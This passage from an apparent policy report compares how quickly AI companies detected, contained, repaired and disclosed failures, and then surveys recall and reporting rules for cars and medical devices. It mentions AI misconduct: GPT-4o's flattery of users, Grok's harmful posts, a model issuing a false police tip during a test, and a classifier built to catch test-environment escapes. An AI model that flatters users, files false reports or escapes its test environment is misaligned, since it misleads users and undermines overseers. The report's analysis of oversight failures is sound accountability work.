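Anthropic is now more likely to notice such a break-in itself. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August, describes a classifier that looks for attempts to escape a testing environment and for unexpected internet access. It blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person, which should cut detection time for that kind of failure from months to seconds. The classifier probably would not have stopped the false tip, because the Haiku test was supposed to use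 live websites and the model did not need to escape from anything.

### Contractors with access to unfiltered models

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (14 August 2026) describes two failures that involved contractors rather than the public. AI companies pay outside firms, called data-labelling vendors, whose workers rate a model's answers or test its safeguards. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) summarises both failures.

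In the first case, a few contractors used a software flaw to get an API key that gave them access to models outside their assigned work. This access stayed open for several weeks. For about two of those weeks, it included Mythos Preview, then among Anthropic's most capable models, without the filters that normally block help with biological weapons. Anthropic learned of the problem from an outside tip in April 2026. It contained the access within 90 minutes and closed the flaw the same day.

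If "several weeks" means three, the 90-minute response made up 0.3% of the time between the start of the failure and its containment. A company could truthfully advertise that response time while leaving out the weeks before it, which mattered more. Anthropic found that nobody had taken model weights or customer data, and it reviewed the logs for signs of weapons work. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, agrees that such work is unlikely and would worry more about someone using the outputs to train a competing model.

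The second failure lasted much longer, from May 2025 to April 2026. During that time, the filters against biological weapons did not run on any traffic from the platforms that contractors used. About 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges. A setting intended for internal use had switched off both the filters and the recording of flagged messages, so the usual review could not reveal the problem. The raw transcripts still existed, so Anthropic was able to search them later.

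Claude Sonnet 5 read everything the contractors had written and flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and 378 of the other 440 came from deliberate attempts to test the safeguards. Staff read the remaining 62, plus 30 randomly chosen testing transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

The weak point is the roughly 380 testing transcripts, because staff read so few of them. By the 3/n rule, finding nothing concerning in 30 transcripts leaves open the possibility that up to a tenth of all 380 were concerning. Anthropic writes that somebody planning an attack could probably have got a job testing safeguards at one of its vendors, and that person's questions would be in these transcripts. Reading all of them would have been a few weeks' work at most.

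The Next Web quotes Anthropic's admission that the discovery suggests "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". thezvi similarly complains that such mistakes tend to last a long time and happen on a large scale.

### All the cases in one table

The table gives the four times, counted from the start of the failure, for every failure with at least one usable date. A blank means the time is unknown. The two cases that began in private conversations are counted from the death, because nobody can date their start.

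| Case | Detection | Containment | Repair | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Seen by many people** | | | | |
| Tay (Microsoft, 2016) | | 16 hours | Never returned | 2 days |
| Gemini images of people (Google, 2024) | | 21 days | About 30 weeks | 22 days |
| GPT-4o flattery (OpenAI, 2025) | Within 3 days | 3 days, in part | 5 days, by rollback | 5 days |
| Grok on South Africa (xAI, 2025) | | A few hours | Within 2 days | Within 2 days |
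| Grok's antisemitic posts (xAI, 2025) | | 16 hours | Within 5 days | 5 days |
| Grok's sexualised images (xAI, 2025–26) | | About 2 weeks, in part | | |
| **Faults spread thinly over many users** | | | | |
| o4-mini snapshot (OpenAI, 2025) | Within a week | Within a week | | |
| Claude Opus server faults (Anthropic, 2025) | | 56.5 hours | | |
| Misrouted Claude requests (Anthropic, 2025) | Over 3 weeks | 30 days | 30 days | 35 days |
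| Shortened GPT-5.2 thinking (OpenAI, 2026) | | 25 days | 25 days | 25 days |
| Claude Code decline (Anthropic, 2026) | | 47 days | 47 days | 50 days |
| **Private conversations** | | | | |
| Character.AI, Setzer case (2024) | | Within 8 months, in part; 21 months for minors' chat | | |
| ChatGPT, Raine case (OpenAI, 2025) | | 171 days, in part | 175 days, in part | 137 days |
| **Agents and internal access** | | | | |
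| Contractors without filters (Anthropic, 2025–26) | | About 11 months | About 11 months | About 15 months |
| Contractors' API key (Anthropic, 2026) | Several weeks | 90 minutes after detection | Same day | At least 4 months |
| Break-in found late (Anthropic, 2026) | About 7 months | About 6 months | | About 8 months |
| Three other break-ins (Anthropic, 2026) | About 3 months | About 3 months | | About 3 months |
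| Hugging Face attack (OpenAI, 2026) | | | | At least 12 days |
| False police tip (Anthropic, 2026) | About 10 weeks | Within 83 days | | 81 days |

One row correctly lists containment before detection. Anthropic stopped the tests in July, which contained the January break-in before anyone had found it. When an action is already complete, such as a break-in or a false tip, containment can only prevent it from happening again.

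Response time varied greatly with the type of harm. Companies contained four of the six widely seen failures within about three days. They typically took 25 to 47 days to contain faults spread thinly over many users, with two quicker exceptions. For harms in private conversations or from agents' actions, even partial containment usually took months.

Differences between companies are much harder to judge, because each company's cases are mostly of one type. All three of xAI's cases were public, while none of Anthropic's eight were, and most of those eight are in the table only because Anthropic disclosed them. Ranking the companies by average response time would make Anthropic one of the slowest, largely because of that disclosure.

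The same company can respond at very different speeds to different kinds of failure. OpenAI took three days to begin containing GPT-4o's flattery, 25 days to correct a reasoning setting, and 171 days after a death to introduce parental controls. Anthropic's server faults within a single summer also varied in length. According to Willison (2025) in *Anthropic status*, faults in two Opus models lasted 56.5 hours, while the misrouting of Sonnet 4 requests continued for a month. The kind of failure therefore seems to explain more than which company faces it, though 19 hand-picked cases can't establish this.

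### Why were some responses faster?

Visibility mainly helps companies detect a harm sooner. The API key and the April break-in were hard to see, so they went unnoticed for weeks or months, but each took a day or less to contain once discovered. Low visibility doesn't explain the delay over the Grok images, which anyone could see for about two weeks, or the 13 months Character.AI took to respond after learning of the problem from a lawsuit. A company can also detect a harm through its own monitoring, without publicity, as OpenAI did with its o4-mini snapshot.

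After a complaint arrives, staff must be able to reproduce the fault. Anthropic failed at first to reproduce the Claude Code problems, which helps explain why they lasted 47 days. Faults in conversations like Raine's are even harder to reproduce. If the safeguards weaken only after hundreds of messages, an engineer who types one worrying sentence into a new chat will get a good answer and may conclude that nothing is wrong.

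The fastest responses also depended on the company having a control it could use immediately and deciding to use it. xAI could reverse a sentence in a prompt, and Anthropic could revoke an API key or stop its tests. Character.AI had a harder job because it had to work out which users were children, but it could at any time have restricted the accounts of users who had declared that they were children. xAI could likewise have turned off image editing on the first day.

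Commercial cost probably explains much of that decision. A company loses no customers by stopping an internal test, and Tay earned no money. Ending chat for minors meant giving up loyal users. Google withdrew images of people for six months, but keeping the feature would also have hurt the company, because every new bad picture was embarrassing it. When a harm is private, keeping the product unchanged costs the company almost nothing until somebody sues.

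Lawsuits can push companies to respond faster. OpenAI released its parental controls 34 days after the Raines sued, and Character.AI announced its teenage model within days of the Texas lawsuit. The timing suggests that the lawsuits had an effect, but they also brought publicity, and companies usually start work on product changes of this size before announcing them. Character.AI's final restriction followed the May 2025 ruling, further lawsuits and a federal inquiry into companion chatbots, so nobody can say which mattered most. Companies can also act quickly without being sued, as Anthropic did when it closed the contractors' access in a day. Legal pressure probably matters most when acting would lose the company money.

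Disagreement over causation had less effect on containment than one might expect. OpenAI denied that ChatGPT caused Raine's death but still changed the product. American evidence law makes that easier, because plaintiffs generally cannot use a later fix to prove fault. The dispute has more effect on whether the company explains itself and pays. A company that denies causing a death is unlikely to publish a frank account of how its product contributed.

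The table is also biased because it includes a hidden failure only if somebody eventually finds it. If more than half of all such failures are never found, the median detection time has no finite value, however quickly companies find the others. The months recorded for hidden harms therefore probably underestimate how long detection usually takes.

### How often do people who were harmed get redress?

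All four times measure when a company stops or explains a failure, not whether the people it harmed get anything. Xiao and colleagues (2025) studied that question using the AIAAIC repository, a public collection of incidents and controversies involving AI and automation. The repository is separate from the AI Incident Database and includes cases such as car crashes and facial recognition as well as chatbots.

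The researchers took all 1,060 complete entries submitted before December 2024 and read what happened after each incident. They found a substantial response, meaning more than words, in 671 incidents. They used a random 200 of these to define ten kinds of response with four goals: acknowledging the harm, attributing responsibility, providing a remedy and reforming the system. A language model, GPT-4 Turbo, then classified the responses in all 1,060 incidents.

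| Response | Share of incidents |
|---|---|
| Statement by the party responsible | 51.0% |
| Investigation | 33.7% |
| Start of legal action | 16.6% |
| Removal of content or product recall | 11.4% |
| Fines or other penalties | 10.8% |
| Change to the AI's design | 10.6% |
| Public outcry | 9.0% |
| Change in law or policy | 7.5% |
| Compensation | 6.1% |
| Permanent end of a product or feature | 4.4% |

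Some form of remedy occurred in 25% of incidents, but this includes fines, which usually go to the state, and recalls, which protect future users. Only compensation gives something material to the people harmed, and it occurred in 65 incidents, or about one in 16. Statements occurred in 51% of incidents, more than eight times as many, but they included denials and attempts to blame others, so this figure is compatible with the earlier finding of only five official, proactive statements in another database.

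The 25% figure depends heavily on definitions. In an earlier version of the paper, Xiao and colleagues reported remedies in 15% of incidents and reforms in 28%, compared with 20% for reforms in the published version. Moving recalls and removals from one group to the other would account for roughly this difference. The figures for single responses are safer to quote.

Those figures also contain errors. When the researchers compared the language model's classifications with their own on 200 incidents, the model was right about the type of response 87% of the time. If it wrongly found compensation in even 3% of the incidents that had none, those errors would account for about 30 of the 65 compensation cases. It may also have missed some real cases, and companies often keep private settlements out of the news.

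The figures cast doubt on the earlier estimate by Mumtaz and colleagues that companies had recalled, suspended or removed the system in 57.5% of incidents. In the AIAAIC study, removals, recalls and permanent shutdowns together account for at most 16%. The two studies used different incidents, and the AIAAIC categories barely cover temporary suspensions, but a gap this large suggests that the keyword search by Mumtaz and colleagues counted many withdrawals that were only demanded or discussed.

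The main reason to expect more compensation in the long run is that lawsuits are slow. The Garcia lawsuit had just begun when it was recorded in the data, and it was settled 13 months after the data end. But even if all 176 incidents with legal action ended in a payment, and none of them were among the 65 that already had one, fewer than a quarter of all incidents would have led to compensation.

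Xiao and colleagues found that regulators were behind the penalties in 101 of the 114 incidents that had them, and that cases regulators started were far more likely to have concrete consequences than cases private individuals started. The people affected appeared mostly as protesters or claimants and had little say in what companies changed. In the Raine case, for example, the parents could sue, but OpenAI decided what the parental controls would do.

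## How are cars and medical devices corrected after sale?

AI companies have mostly decided for themselves when to report a failure and how to fix it. In the United States, makers of cars and medical devices already sell AI software under compulsory reporting and recall rules, which cover much smaller failures than the AI-specific reporting laws do. For example, the operator of a driverless taxi has to tell the government if the taxi dents a parked car, but a developer usually doesn't have to report that its chatbot gave a million people poor advice.

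### Crash reports for automated cars

The US road safety agency, NHTSA, has required crash reports on automated vehicles since 2021. The current order, *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on 16 June 2025. It covers driverless systems and driver-assistance systems that steer and brake while a human supervises. A company must report a crash if the system was on during the crash or at any time in the 30 seconds before it.

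The company has five calendar days to report a crash if somebody died or went to hospital, an air bag opened, or a vehicle hit a pedestrian, cyclist or other unprotected person. The same deadline applies if a crash involving a driverless system leaves a vehicle needing a tow. The company must report less serious driverless crashes that damage property by the 15th of the following month. A company that reports late or untruthfully risks a penalty of up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

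The five days start when the company receives information about the crash from any source, including a news story, a lawsuit or the vehicle itself, even if nobody has verified it. This is stricter than a deadline that starts only when the company decides that an incident qualifies.

Until 2025, companies had one day to report the worst crashes to NHTSA. The agency's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* explain that NHTSA often didn't follow up for several days anyway, and that most companies call it at once about a notable crash. For example, a driverless car run by Waymo, a sister company of Google, struck a child near a school on 23 January 2026. Waymo told NHTSA that day, and the formal report arrived on 28 January.

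The order covers only crashes, which leaves a large gap. If a car drives past a stopped school bus and misses the children, its operator does not have to report the incident under this order.

### Recall by software update

A car manufacturer that finds a safety defect must notify NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, and fix the defect free of charge. If the manufacturer refuses, the agency can order a recall. Manufacturers can often fix software defects over a mobile network, without a visit to a garage. Even then, the legal process produces a public document that gives the cause, the dates and the remedy. AI developers publish this kind of information only when they choose to.

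Sometimes a company has to limit the danger before it has a fix. In a 2026 recall over flooded roads, NHTSA recorded that Waymo had tightened its weather limits and updated its maps in every affected car by 20 April, while it was still developing the final remedy. NHTSA also reported that Waymo restricted freeway driving after its cars were found to be at risk of entering closed construction zones at speed. Both notices describe the temporary measure separately from the repair.

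### Cruise and the missing sentence

On 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a unit of General Motors. The Cruise car braked but hit her. It stopped, then started moving again and dragged her about 20 feet.

According to NHTSA's *Consent Order*, Cruise gave the agency a video on 3 October that included the dragging. Later that day, it filed the written report then due within one day, but the report's description of the crash left out what the car did after it first stopped. A second report, on 11 October, also left this out. Cruise first described the dragging in a report on 3 November, 32 days after the crash. NHTSA asserted that the company had known about the dragging from the start.

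California acted sooner, announcing on 24 October that it had suspended Cruise's driverless permits with immediate effect (California DMV, 2023, *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension*). CBS News reported that the grounds included unsafe vehicles and misrepresented safety information. Within days, Cruise grounded its driverless cars across the country (Hull and Welch, 2023, *GM's Cruise grounds its entire fleet of driverless vehicles*). About a month after the crash, it recalled all 950 of its cars (Fortune, 2024) for a software update.

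In September 2024, Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty for the reports and to accept at least two years of extra oversight. Every 90 days it had to report its software updates, its known traffic violations and the measures it used to judge its own safety. In November, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California announced a further $500,000 payment (*Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*). Prosecutors agreed to defer a criminal charge under a three-year agreement, according to Claims Journal (2024).

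The two payments were small for a company of this size. Losing the permits hurt Cruise much more, because it could no longer run driverless taxis in its home city. General Motors stopped funding the taxi business in December 2024, though high costs and competition also contributed to that decision. Chatbot developers need no such permit, so a regulator has none to suspend when a developer files a misleading report.

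The case also shows why a report needs to include the underlying record. NHTSA had the video on the first day, so it could check the written account against what the car did.

### Waymo and the school buses

On 20 August 2025, Waymo released a software update that made its cars less safe around school buses. The cars already had a long-standing feature that kept them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles, and the update added a new method of predicting what other road users would do. Together, these could cause the software to treat a car waiting at a stopped school bus as blocking the bus, and the car would drive on while the bus's red lights were still flashing. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) gives Waymo's account of the cause and most of the dates below.

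| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Mid-September 2025 | Most of the fleet has the new software |
| 22 September | Waymo's monitoring records the first case it later links to the fault |
| 17 October | NHTSA opens an investigation |
| 30 October | Waymo decides to send out a fix ahead of its normal schedule |
| 5–17 November | All 3,067 affected cars receive the fix |
| 20 November | Austin's school district asks Waymo to stop driving at school travel times |
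| 5 December | Waymo announces a recall |
| 9 November 2026 | NHTSA announces an inquiry into whether the fix worked |

Waymo's own engineers found the cause in October while looking into a rise in cases of its cars driving around stopped school buses. But NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) records that the agency's investigation started with a news story about one such case in Atlanta. The agency reasoned that a fleet driving two million miles a week had probably done the same thing before.

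The Atlanta story led the school district in Austin, Texas, to check the cameras on its own buses. Its drivers had reported nothing, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*, but the video showed repeated violations. By 20 November the district had counted 19. Its letter to Waymo, Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), described a car passing a bus while a student was still in the road.

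Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported that Waymo declined to suspend service at school travel times, saying its fixes were sufficient. Suspending service would have been an easy way to contain the problem until it was clear whether the fixes worked. A district police official told The Texas Tribune (2026) that human drivers tend not to reoffend after a ticket, but "The Waymos were not learning". A ticket changes how a driving system behaves only if someone at Waymo updates the software in response.

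### Did the violations continue?

It is hard to tell how much Waymo's software fix helped prevent school bus violations. Austin ISD complained that five of the 19 violations came after Waymo's letter of 5 November had assured it that updates were in place. Those five are weak evidence against the fix, because some of the cars may still have had the old software. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles* dates the last of the 19 to 14 November, three days before the rollout finished. Waymo's assurance was therefore premature, whether or not the fix worked.

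Every car had the fix by 1 December, so a violation that day, reported in FOX Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars*, is harder to explain away. The district's count had reached 24 by mid-January, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*.

Before the fix, Austin had about 1.5 violations a week. Allowing three weeks for holidays, a little over five school weeks passed between the end of the rollout and mid-January. At the old rate, there would have been about eight violations in that time, and the district found five. Even if nothing had changed, there would be roughly a one-in-five chance of five or fewer. Waymo told The Independent that it had seen "material improvement", which may be right, but the Austin figures alone can't confirm it.

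One later violation had a different cause, according to the preliminary account in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), from the NTSB, the federal accident investigators. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car stopped for a school bus and sent a remote worker in Michigan a query about whether the bus had its signals on. The worker wrongly answered no, and the car drove past. Five human drivers passed the same bus. An update that corrects how the car's software handles blocking a bus won't prevent this kind of mistake by a remote worker.

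The district's 19 violations probably had other causes too. They began on 19 August, the day before Waymo released the faulty software, whereas Waymo linked only 12 traffic citations to the fault, all from 25 September onwards. A recall repairs the defect that the company describes, which may be only part of the problem.

NHTSA's new inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents happened after Waymo said the fix was complete. This would be true even if the fix had cut the rate of violations by two-thirds, because the fix had been in use for almost a year by then, while the faulty version was in wide use for only about two months. Waymo says it has had no school bus citation since March 2026, according to St-Pierre (2026), in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo*, but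 a violation can lead to a citation only if someone notices it.

The regulator took almost a year to open a formal inquiry into whether a two-week repair had worked, and nobody had agreed beforehand what result would count as success.

### Locked and adaptive medical software

Medical device rules deal with that problem more directly. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews AI medical software, such as programs that look for strokes in brain scans. In a 2019 discussion paper, it distinguished locked algorithms from adaptive ones. A locked algorithm gives the same result every time it receives the same input and doesn't change with use. An adaptive algorithm changes its behaviour during use through a defined learning process.

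A chatbot with fixed weights fits neither description perfectly, because use doesn't change it but its answers still vary.

Device makers must report deaths and serious injuries that their product may have caused or contributed to, normally within 30 calendar days of learning of them. They must also report malfunctions that hurt nobody but would be likely to cause death or serious injury if they happened again. The deadline is five working days when the maker has to act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm. The malfunction rule covers near misses that the car order leaves out. But makers can only report failures that someone notices, and when software misses a small tumour, the patient and doctor may not find out for a year, if ever.

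### Approval in advance for an update

Locking an algorithm makes it predictable but also makes it slow to improve, because a significant change can require a new FDA review. Congress created a way around this in December 2022, the predetermined change control plan. The FDA issued final guidance on such plans for AI devices two years later. A plan has three parts:

- a description of the changes the maker intends to make;
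- a protocol for making and testing them, including the results they must achieve;
- an assessment of their benefits and risks.

Suppose a company sells software that finds collapsed lungs on X-rays, and it works poorly with a new type of scanner. The company's plan might allow retraining on images from that scanner. The new version would have to find at least 95% of collapsed lungs in 2,000 X-rays from hospitals that supplied no training data, with false alarms on no more than 10% of healthy patients. If the version passes, the company can release it without another application. The company can't use the plan to release a version that finds only 93% of collapsed lungs, or to sell the software for detecting cancer, because that would be a new purpose.

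The main advantage of such a plan is that the maker sets the pass mark, with the regulator's agreement, before it knows the result. But a plan covers only changes that somebody foresaw, so a company that discovers an unexpected fault may still need a new review.

### How often do AI devices go wrong?

A study published in *JAMA Health Forum* in 2025 looked for recalls among 950 AI-enabled devices that the FDA had authorised by November 2024. Sixty of the devices (6.3%) had a total of 182 recalls, most often because of wrong diagnoses or measurements. About 43% of those 182 recalls came within a year of the device's authorisation.

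The share of early recalls may also be overstated because many of the devices were new. A device authorised in 2023, for example, could not have had a recall in its fifth year before the study ended. Even so, dozens of recalls within a year suggest that review before sale missed problems that ordinary use exposed quickly.

The recalls mostly affected products without reported clinical validation, meaning evidence of how well the software works on real patients or their data. Manufacturers bring most AI devices to market by showing that they are substantially equivalent to an existing product, which often requires no clinical trial. Better validation could plausibly have caught some of the faults, but the study can't prove this, since companies that pay for validation may also be more careful in other ways. Recall data also leave out any faults that nobody found.

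### What would work for a general-purpose model?

The reporting duty would be the easiest to apply to AI, especially NHTSA's rule on when the reporting deadline starts to run. Under a similar rule, a developer couldn't wait to report a death until it had proved that its chatbot contributed. A lawsuit would start the deadline, and warnings from the developer's own software about a user's messages might too.

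A power to order fixes would also work for AI models, at least those on the developer's own servers. The school bus case suggests that regulators should also be able to require temporary limits and a date for checking the repair. Otherwise a company can install an update and declare the problem fixed, leaving outsiders to count any further failures.

Tests agreed in advance are perhaps the most promising idea to borrow. In August 2026 OpenAI released its update to GPT-5.6 Sol even though the model did worse than its predecessor in simulated self-harm conversations. If OpenAI had agreed with a regulator that no update could do worse on that test, it would have had to fix the model or make its case to the regulator before the release.

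But such a plan needs a defined purpose, and a general-purpose model doesn't have one. The X-ray software does one job, so 2,000 X-rays can test it reasonably well. A single chatbot drafts contracts, comforts teenagers and answers questions about cleaning products. A regulator could usefully agree on tests for a few dangerous subjects, but the model could pass all of them and still fail at something nobody had listed.

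Recalls also depend on knowing where the product is. Waymo owned all 3,067 cars, so it could update every one in 12 days and did not have to notify other owners. A developer has similar control over a model on its own servers, but it has no list of everyone who downloaded an open-weight model. It also often has no way to reach people who acted on bad advice the model gave through another company's product.

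The hardest part of these systems to apply to AI models is agreement on what counts as a failure. Passing a stopped school bus is illegal and a camera can record it, but the clinicians who rated ChatGPT's replies to distressed users often disagreed about which were acceptable. Even for cars, people agree more about individual events than about overall safety. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reported in July that the government was still working on requirements for how driverless cars behave. A planned NHTSA rule listed by the Office of Management and Budget would identify repeatable tests and measures of their safety. NHTSA would first ask for public comment on how to do this.
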